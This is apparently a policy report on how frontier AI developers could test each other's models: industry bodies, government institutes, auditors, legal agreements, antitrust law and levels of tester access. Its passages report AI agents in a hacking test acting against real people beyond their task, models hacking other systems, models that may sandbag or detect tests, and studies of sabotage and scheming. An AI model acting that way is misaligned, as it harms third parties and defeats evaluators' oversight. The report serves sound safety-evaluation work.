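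If SAFA only certifies auditors and sets standards, it is not a red team, and CAISI remains the nearest thing the US has to a single outside body that tests every company. If SAFA also runs tests, the companies will be paying their own examiner, and sooner or later SAFA and CAISI will disagree about a model. Nobody has said whose verdict would count. A decent argument for limiting SAFA to certification and standards is that an organisation that both writes and runs a test has nobody to tell it that the test is bad.

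Coverage is just as unsettled. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluating. The working group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. The group had not worked out who could join or how.

The people under discussion for the top posts came from both parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not yet contacted some of the others.

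As of early December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a rulebook. Stan noted in September that nobody had said what enforcement powers SAFA would have, and that still seems to be true. As planned, SAFA would copy FINRA's structure but not its compulsory membership or federal supervision, which account for most of FINRA's effectiveness.

The industry already has a weaker body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. It publishes guidance such as *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* and helps members share information on threats, but it does not inspect them. 李 cites someone who had worked with the Forum and was sceptical of SAFA because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. The Forum's history gives this some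 support, since three of its four founders now think they need another organisation.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The best-known and most encouraging example of rivals inspecting each other comes from nuclear power. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to it. They joined largely because a serious accident at one company's plant could hurt all of them, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

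INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Its permanent staff lead the team, but some members are on loan from other operators, so a maintenance manager from one company may review the work of a maintenance manager at another. The team spends around two weeks on site, watching people do their jobs, interviewing them, and observing how control room crews handle emergencies on a simulator. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The borrowed staff go home with ideas for their own plants and some sense of what an inspector would find there.

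INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, so it relies on other pressures to make operators act on its findings. One is embarrassment, since chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, in front of the peers whose opinion on the subject they are most likely to respect. Another is money, since the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up both pressures.

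The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the effect of criticism from other operators depends on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president resigned early in 1988.

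AI companies share the utilities' reason to cooperate, but most of the other conditions are missing. Utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could lend an engineer to a utility two states away without helping a competitor. A researcher on loan from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic would see what a direct competitor was building. Unlike reactors, AI models don't need a federal licence, and no insurer can put a frontier developer out of business by refusing cover. Reactors also change little between inspections, while developers replace their models every few months, so INPO's two-year cycle would miss several generations.

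There is also less agreement about what the inspectors should look for. INPO's teams could draw on decades of naval and civilian experience of what a well-run reactor looks like, but nobody has comparable experience of running a frontier AI company safely.

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that its members will be candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold its copies of those reports from the public. An AI version that was equally secretive might improve the companies' practices, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it.

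INPO's use of mixed teams would transfer fairly well to AI. Permanent staff with no product to sell could choose the tests and write the report, working with specialists who are on loan from several developers and know where training tends to go wrong. No single rival would control the result or see everything. This would provide most of the benefit of a rival's skill without a separate agreement for every pair of companies.

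### Government institutes

Government testers don't compete with the companies and don't need their money. They do depend on politicians, and 2026 gave several examples.

CAISI took the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The change fits President Trump's September order that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The abbreviation CAISI is still in common use.

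In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models, and the large developers agreed to it at a White House meeting in early August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and that the administration does not plan to publish it, so the public can't see which models it covers or what thresholds it sets. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks who may read the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

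Britain had already run into that last problem. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI got its access back after 17 days but had no legal means of objecting. It relies on the goodwill of the companies, which evidently need to stay on good terms with Washington.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same complaint in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They noted that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about incidents. Companies also have no obligation to act when the institute judges a model more dangerous than they do. The committee's list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements includes the lack of legal powers over access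 and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. New powers would have limited effect, since most leading developers are based in the US or China, outside British jurisdiction.

UK AISI has not asked for such powers and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Its plan of 12 October is to work with developers on technical best practice that could later feed into formal standards. It argues that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that several practices for managing risk have fallen behind. This is probably the only realistic approach for an institute whose access depends on developers' goodwill, but it leaves developers free to ignore the guidance.

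Independence doesn't make a tester careful. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It could then resume most of the work. Meta's contractor also had an accident that summer. Anyone choosing an organiser should ask how well it can contain a model as well as attack one.

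UK AISI deserves some credit for publishing the incident and the repairs. A company under the same pressure might have said less.

Government testers from nine countries and the EU, including Britain and the US, also work together through a network that finished its first joint guidance on best practice in 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). Common methods would let one institute's results count in another country and spare developers from repeating the same test for each institute, though such methods would not have helped UK AISI during the 17 days.

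Congress may eventually settle the matter of legal powers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. The proposals differ on who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations. None of the three has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it did.

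### The White House Accord and hired auditors

For now, the scheme with actual dates relies on contractors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are technical controls, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits and board oversight. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work on keeping their models from hacking into other systems, which two of the signatories' models had recently done.

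Trump compared the Accord to a constitution. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports the phrase "morally binding", which means the Accord is not legally binding. Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies first agreed on deadlines for the Accord on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*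 quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by that date to review compliance.

These are short deadlines, and six large developers hiring outside auditors at once is more than any earlier voluntary scheme has achieved. But the companies only have to hire the auditors by New Year's Eve, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company picks its own auditor, and the published list includes no qualifications for auditors, no minimum access and no duty to publish the results.

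SAFA was supposed to certify auditors, which would fill part of this gap. But even on its own timetable, it might not exist until after the companies have hired their auditors. In that case, the first auditors will set the pattern for later audits, and a company that has found a lenient auditor will have little reason to welcome a certifier that disapproves of its choice.

An audit in this sense is also broader than red-teaming and possibly shallower. An auditor could satisfy the Accord by checking that the company has controls and follows its own procedures, without attacking the controls. Requiring some attack testing as well would take little extra effort, and the January standards would be a good place to add that requirement.

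### Whose interests the evaluators serve

Smaller companies object that the largest ones are writing the rules for everybody. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The secret American review framework adds to the problem because smaller developers may have to plan around thresholds they can't read.

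The usual reply is that only a few companies have built models at this level, so only they know what testing is practical, and that a rule for frontier models doesn't affect anyone else. That is true until smaller companies catch up and have to follow rules their competitors wrote. Publishing the thresholds and giving non-members a vote on them would address much of the complaint. So would a government supervisor with the power to reject SAFA's rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject FINRA's. SAFA's founders originally asked for such a supervisor, which may also help with the antitrust problems that agreements among competitors raise.

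Developers of open models worry that a standard measuring how long a company's filters withstand attack would fail every open model, however harmless. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. Testing would also be harder for a university group or a start-up to afford than for Google.

SAFA's planners at first intended to leave open models out. That solves this problem, but it leaves untested the models that someone refused by Claude or ChatGPT would try next. It would probably be better to test what open models can do without any safeguards, and to do so before release, because the developer can't recall them afterwards. The British MPs treated irreversible release as a separate gap for much the same reason. A model that couldn't do serious harm would then pass without any filters,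 and its developer would have no reason to complain of a barrier.

Auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them, and there is reasonable evidence on how to reduce this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder in AI, because a language model is harder to measure than a smokestack. The Accord neither pools fees nor assigns auditors, though both would be simple enough.

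Nonprofit evaluators don't charge developers a fee, but they still depend on them. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. It also needs each company to grant it access for future evaluations. Even an honest evaluator in that position might soften a sentence or accept a narrower scope than it wanted. Fixed terms of access that a company can't cancel after an unfavorable report would help more than further statements that evaluators are independent.

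Another objection is that many evaluators come from one movement, effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. The movement has supplied much of the field's staff and money. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made grants to Apollo Research, the evaluator that worked with OpenAI on tests for scheming. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

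The candidates for SAFA's scientific advisers show how small the circle of experts is. According to 李, they included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, and METR began as a project of a research centre he founded. If he took the post, he would have ties to a developer, the government tester, a leading nonprofit evaluator and the industry's own body.

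The people who worried about AI early are naturally the ones who learned to test it, and their shared beliefs don't make their measurements wrong. Those beliefs also push evaluators towards finding danger, against the commercial pressure on everyone else, so the bias may be useful on average. But it can't correct leniency towards a company full of former colleagues, or a habit of looking for takeover plots and neglecting more ordinary harms such as fraud. Bringing in people from banking security, weapons control or child protection would widen the search. Publishing methods in enough detail for a hostile reader to rerun the tests would build more trust than balancing the membership of a committee.

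Outside evaluators also depend on people inside the company, who know which results looked odd and which questions to ask, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is relevant here. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

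The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be largely accurate, because a researcher can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while doing what an evaluator needs. The public evidence doesn't show what the three disclosed or whether the rule was clear. Whoever was right, other OpenAI staff now have a reason to tell METR less, and METR can't know what they leave out. Any organiser, whether SAFA, CAISI or a hired auditor, would need the company to state in writing what staff may tell the testers, and to let them say it without going through a manager first.

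## The legal agreement

A company that attacks a competitor's chatbot without permission breaks the terms it accepted when it opened its account, and may also break the law. Other outside testers have the same problem. Whoever runs the tests therefore needs the owner's written consent, and testers who work for a rival need the most detailed terms.

### Why ordinary terms of service get in the way

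An AI company's usage policy lists what people may not ask its models to do, and its terms of service make that list legally binding. Red-teamers spend most of their time making these prohibited requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited jailbreaking and similar research.

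The usual penalty is a closed account. The paper's 23 authors knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who was investigating whether it plagiarised existing pictures. Suspended users get no refund, so persistent researchers can soon lose hundreds of dollars.

A lawsuit is less likely but possible. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted work. Courts have not settled whether either law covers tricking a chatbot with words. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI made a related argument, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

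Rivals face a further obstacle because the companies' terms ban using their models to build competing products. Anthropic invoked its ban when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, and OpenAI and Google have long had similar terms. The bans are meant to prevent distillation, but they also cover a lot of honest safety work. For example, Anthropic's staff might find a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT, then train Claude's classifier on the transcripts to catch the same trick. Read literally, OpenAI's terms forbid this, although it is one of the main reasons to test across companies. Permission to run the attack wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic would also need permission to train on the transcripts.

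### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises to outside researchers. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone who researches in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any conflicting terms of service and treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud law. Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any account it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for a set period, usually 90 days.

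It is hard to tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. The paper suggests letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance, with each institution responsible for any misuse of the access it grants. Alternatively, the company could judge each case after a suspension, through an appeals process that outsiders can inspect. Either way, the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that power for themselves, even in their protections for security research.

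The proposal would not protect researchers from prosecution or from lawsuits by injured third parties, because a company can give up only its own claims. Generating some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but a later administration can change that policy, and it may not cover research into AI misbehaviour unrelated to security. Researchers asked for an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks, but the US Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024.

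A safe harbour would help rivals only a little. The proposal covers public-interest research on models already on sale, and it defines good faith partly by whether the researcher uses the findings mainly to promote safety, which a competitor would struggle to prove. The waiver would also cover only the research itself, so the ban on building competing models might still apply to whatever the tester did next. The proposal is much better suited to academics and outsiders who enter open contests.

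Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. A summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also lists Cohere as a partial exception, because it allowed deliberate stress testing, though without an explicit legal promise. Anthropic began paying invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, and OpenAI ran similar programmes in 2025. These programmes permit attacks, but the companies still choose who takes part, and Longpre and colleagues wanted to end that favouritism. No leading developer appears to have made both promises in full.

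### What two companies have to settle

**Scope.** The agreement has to list the exact model versions, products and methods that the testers may attack. A vague list mostly hurts the tester, because attacking anything not on it still breaches the ordinary terms. Contracts for conventional security tests often forbid tricking the client's employees. Copying that rule would put identity checks and human review of accounts largely off limits, leaving the same gap that the 2025 exchange left.

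**Permission.** The owner has to state that the agreement overrides its terms of service and that it authorises the testing under computer fraud and copyright laws. It also has to tell the staff who run its automatic bans about the testing, or its software may close the testers' accounts. If the testers reach the model through another company's cloud service, that company must also agree, because it has its own terms. Permission should last for a fixed period, since an owner that can withdraw it at any time can end a test that is going badly for it.

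**Data.** Restrictions on data need to apply to the owner as well as the tester, because the owner's logs record every attack the tester tried. An owner who reads them during the test can fix each hole as it appears and end up with a flattering result. In the deal they nearly signed in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed not to keep the other's data. That protects secrets, but it also means nobody can check the transcripts if the companies later disagree about a finding, or discover that a lenient tester left something out. An independent body could hold a sealed copy of the transcripts for a while.

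**Training.** The agreement should treat the attacks and the answers differently, because a total ban on training with the results, though simple, would waste much of the test's value. The testers wrote the attacks, so their company can reasonably use them, along with a record of which ones worked, to strengthen its own safeguards. It should not train on the other model's answers or written reasoning, because those can transfer ability. A breach would be hard to detect, but a safety test can get by with thousands of queries, and a cap on the number would limit the damage. By comparison, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, recounts that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models.

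**Trade secrets.** The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so even companies that trust each other need a confidentiality clause. Testers learn fairly little from a black-box test, in which they see only inputs and outputs, but much more from testing an unreleased model or examining how a filter works. Companies planning a merger have the same problem and often use a "clean team", a few named people who see the other side's information and stay away from competing products for a time. A clean team wouldn't stop a tester from resigning and joining a third developer, since California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most bans on changing employers.

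**Dangerous material.** If a test of biological safeguards succeeds, the testers may obtain the instructions that the safeguards were meant to block. Only a few named people should be able to read such answers, and the report should record that the model helped but omit what it wrote. A contract also can't authorise a crime. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when nobody copied them from the government, and generating sexual images of children is illegal whatever the reason. The companies would have to leave out tests that could produce such material, or run them with a government agency where the law allows it.

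**Liability.** The companies can easily agree not to sue each other over a slow server or a crashed service. Harm to third parties is harder to cover because they haven't signed the agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, it was clear whose model and sandbox had failed because both were OpenAI's. In a cross-company test, one company's model could escape from another company's sandbox, and each could blame the other. The agreement should specify in advance who pays. It makes most sense for the company that could have prevented the accident to pay. That would usually be the tester, unless the model's owner knew of a hazard and didn't mention it.

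**Publication.** The public will see only good results if the owner can veto the report, but a tester free to publish anything could use it to advertise against a competitor. The owner can fairly correct errors and remove trade secrets or dangerous details before publication. It should not be able to change the conclusions, though it could publish a reply beside them. Both companies also need to be free to tell a government about a serious danger, regardless of the contract's other confidentiality terms.

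### How antitrust law treats testing

Competitors who sign any agreement with each other have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that US courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few practices, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves (*per se*), and good intentions are no defence. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A company that loses a private case normally pays three times the damage it caused.

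An agreement between companies to test each other's models and share the results should fall under the rule of reason. It doesn't set a price or limit what anyone sells, each company still decides for itself how to respond to the findings, and customers may get safer products.

An agreement to delay a release is much riskier because the companies are agreeing to sell less for a time. Felstead notes that a court could readily see a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, one of the classic offences under the Act. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. AI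 companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

The simplest protection is for the test agreement to leave every release decision to the company that owns the model. The drawback is that a rival could find a serious fault before launch and have no contractual way to delay the release.

Sharing results also carries some risk, especially if the testers learn prices, costs or launch plans. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from each other, so a change in the law might not have made much difference.

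EU law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Felstead quotes the EU's view that joint research is most likely to help when the partners "contribute complementary skills, assets or activities". Two frontier developers have much the same skills, but each has a model that the other can't fully examine, so a testing agreement would have a reasonable case for exemption.

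### Whether companies need an exemption

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. He pointed to airlines, which have long cooperated on safety while competing for passengers.

Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted government guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them about agreements to slow releases, which are harder to defend than testing. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called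 the companies' request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Supporters of a narrower exemption argue that companies avoid useful cooperation because they can't be sure it is legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, contends that company lawyers won't let researchers simply contact their counterparts at other companies. It cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

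The government has also become less helpful. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department will review a specific proposal on request, but the review often takes months. New guidelines wouldn't protect companies from claims under state law or bind private plaintiffs, and consumers have already sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

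These are good arguments for protecting urgent, informal conversations, but they are weaker for a planned test. Companies that spend months negotiating a contract could ask for a Justice Department review while they negotiate. They could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. Just Security argues that the Act rarely suits AI security work because formal contracts are often impractical, but cross-company testing needs a formal contract anyway. OpenAI therefore seems to be right about testing, but it would be reckless to be as confident about an agreed delay.

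### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) on 23 July 2026, with a House version from Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to test for, evaluate or reduce certain AI risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so the term would easily cover a rival's red team.

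The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that undermines people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- unauthorised access that creates one of those dangers or benefits a hostile country

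Much of the 2025 exchange would fall outside this list. Anthropic's tests of whether models help with biological weapons would probably qualify, and OpenAI's tests for scheming might, but tests for flattery and made-up facts would not. An agreement covering both kinds of test could endanger the protection, because the bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of the activity to serve another purpose. Companies would be safer putting the tests that don't qualify in a separate contract.

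A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and solely for that purpose. It would also need internal controls to prevent what it learned from being used for anything else. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, so companies could not use the exchange of test results as cover for shunning a developer that refused to take part.

The bill would also protect agreements to delay development or release if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed limits. The public could not obtain those notices under freedom of information law. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop any collaboration that was likely to increase the risks overall.

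The exemption would help testing mainly by reassuring the companies. It covers only antitrust law, so they would still need every clause on permission, secrets and damage. Google supports the bill, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office, as do the advocacy group Encode AI and several industry associations.

The bill's progress is harder to follow because its sponsors have tried more than one route. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a similar exemption in June, apparently for the House version of the annual defence bill. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. In September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff bill had become part of the defence bill, but it is not clear whether the exemption survived later negotiations.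 PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the separate Senate bill as still with the Judiciary Committee. Congress does not appear to have enacted either version by early December.

Even the law that the sponsors took as their model, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is temporary. It lets companies exchange information about hacking threats without antitrust liability. In November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend its protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*).

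### A workable agreement

The outline below is for two developers testing each other's released models. Each would be both tester and owner, which should discourage either from demanding terms it wouldn't accept for itself. The time limits are suggestions.

| Subject | Proposed term | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A dated list of models, products and methods, including some tests of account checks | Owners, over tests that involve deceiving staff |
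| Permission | Overrides the terms of service for six months; the owner can pause testing only for a specific danger | Owners, who will want to end access at will |
| Data | Both sides delete transcripts after 90 days; an independent body keeps a sealed copy for a year, without dangerous answers | Both, since a court could demand the copy |
| Training | Testers may reuse their attacks and the record of which worked, but not the model's answers; a cap limits queries | Owners, over any reuse; testers, over the cap |
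| Trade secrets | Named testers do no competing product work for six months | Testers' employers, who will lose skilled staff |
| Dangerous material | A short list of readers, encrypted storage and early deletion; illegal tests are out of scope | Testers, who will have less evidence to show |
| Damage | Testers pay for failures of their own set-up; owners pay if they concealed a known hazard | Both, especially over harm to third parties |
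| Publication | Owners get 30 days to correct errors and request removal of secrets; an independent reviewer settles disputes; conclusions stay | Owners, if the results are bad |
| Competition | No exchange of prices, costs or launch plans; each company makes its own release decisions | Safety staff, who may want a failed test to delay a launch |

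## What access the testers need

Testers' access can range from an ordinary customer account to working inside the company's office. Testers with too little access can follow a good agreement fully and still not know what their results mean. In their 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other roughly the access a customer gets, with some filters turned off. By the autumn of 2026, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic.

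### Seven levels of access

| Access | What testers can learn | What they still can't tell | Risks and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards | Why an attack failed | Little beyond what any customer poses |
| Higher limits and no bans | How much effort a persistent attacker needs | Whether the company would have caught that attacker | Bulk copying of answers; theft of an exempt account |
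| A version with safeguards removed | What the model is able to do | How good the safeguards are, without the normal version to compare | Leaks of dangerous answers; accidents involving real systems |
| Descriptions of safeguards and past test results | Where to look, and what the company has never tested | Whether the descriptions are accurate | A leak would help attackers; engineers must answer questions |
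| Internal reasoning text | Why a model acted as it did, and whether it suspected a test | Any reasoning the model didn't write down | A rival could train on the text |
| Weights and training data | Whether the model has abilities or aims that questioning misses | How the company runs the model day to day | Theft of the whole product; weeks of engineering work |
| Presence inside the company | Whether staff follow their own rules, and what unreleased models do | Whatever staff hold back or the testers never think to ask | Exposure of research and business plans; the most staff time |

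One level of access doesn't automatically include the others. Testers who hold a model's weights on their own computers can't test the company's filters because they don't have them, and a tester working at the company may never get access to the weights. An agreement should list each kind of access separately.

Descriptions of the safeguards probably help testers the most for the effort of providing them. Using them makes a test less realistic, since a real attacker doesn't have them, but a real attacker may have months to work out what an engineer could explain in ten minutes. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. However, the descriptions may be missing or wrong. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations don't systematically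 list the ways people could misuse their systems. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months without anyone there noticing (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). An outsider who trusted Anthropic's description during those months would have missed the gap too.

Reasoning text matters most in tests of a model's tendencies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at UK AISI, had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. When a Claude model behaved well, they could check whether it had written that the scenario looked like a test. They had to infer from GPT-5's behaviour whether it suspected a test, so the same good score is weaker evidence for GPT-5.

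Testers of AI agents need access to more than the model. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that a model's harness, the software around it, can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Testers who build their own harness may therefore be measuring a system no customer uses. Solaiman added that reproducing a test can require the model's weights.

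### Why testing a safeguard takes two versions of the model

If testers spend a week trying to get a chatbot to help them make a toxin and fail, the safeguards may be strong, or the chatbot may lack useful information about toxins. Testers can't tell which from the public version alone. If the chatbot only lacked the information, the company could put the same weak safeguards on its next model, which may have much more of it.

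Testers can measure what the safeguards achieve by setting the same tasks for two versions of the model, one with its safeguards and one without. If the unprotected version completes 70 out of 100 tasks and the protected version, under attack, completes 7, the safeguards have reduced the number of tasks attackers can complete by 90%. If the unprotected version also completes only 7, the safeguards have made no measurable difference. Anyone who tested only the protected version would report 7 out of 100 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

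The comparison also exposes jailbreaks that produce useless answers. The 2024 StrongREJECT paper, whose benchmark OpenAI adapted for its tests of Claude, found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse as well as less guarded. A chatbot may agree to help and then give instructions that wouldn't work. Testers need the unprotected version to see how good the answer could have been.

The agreement should define "unprotected," because the term can mean different things. Switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place. To remove those too, the developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which never learned to refuse, or train the refusals away afterwards. The protected and unprotected versions should come from the same stage of training, or they may differ in ability as well as in safeguards. A third version, with trained refusals but no filters, would help testers tell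 whether the refusals or the filters stopped an attack.

Even the score with safeguards off is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The testers may lack the skill to bring out its full abilities, or the model may underperform on purpose when it detects signs of a test. Letting testers train the model a little on similar tasks helps with both problems, but it gives them access closer to having the weights.

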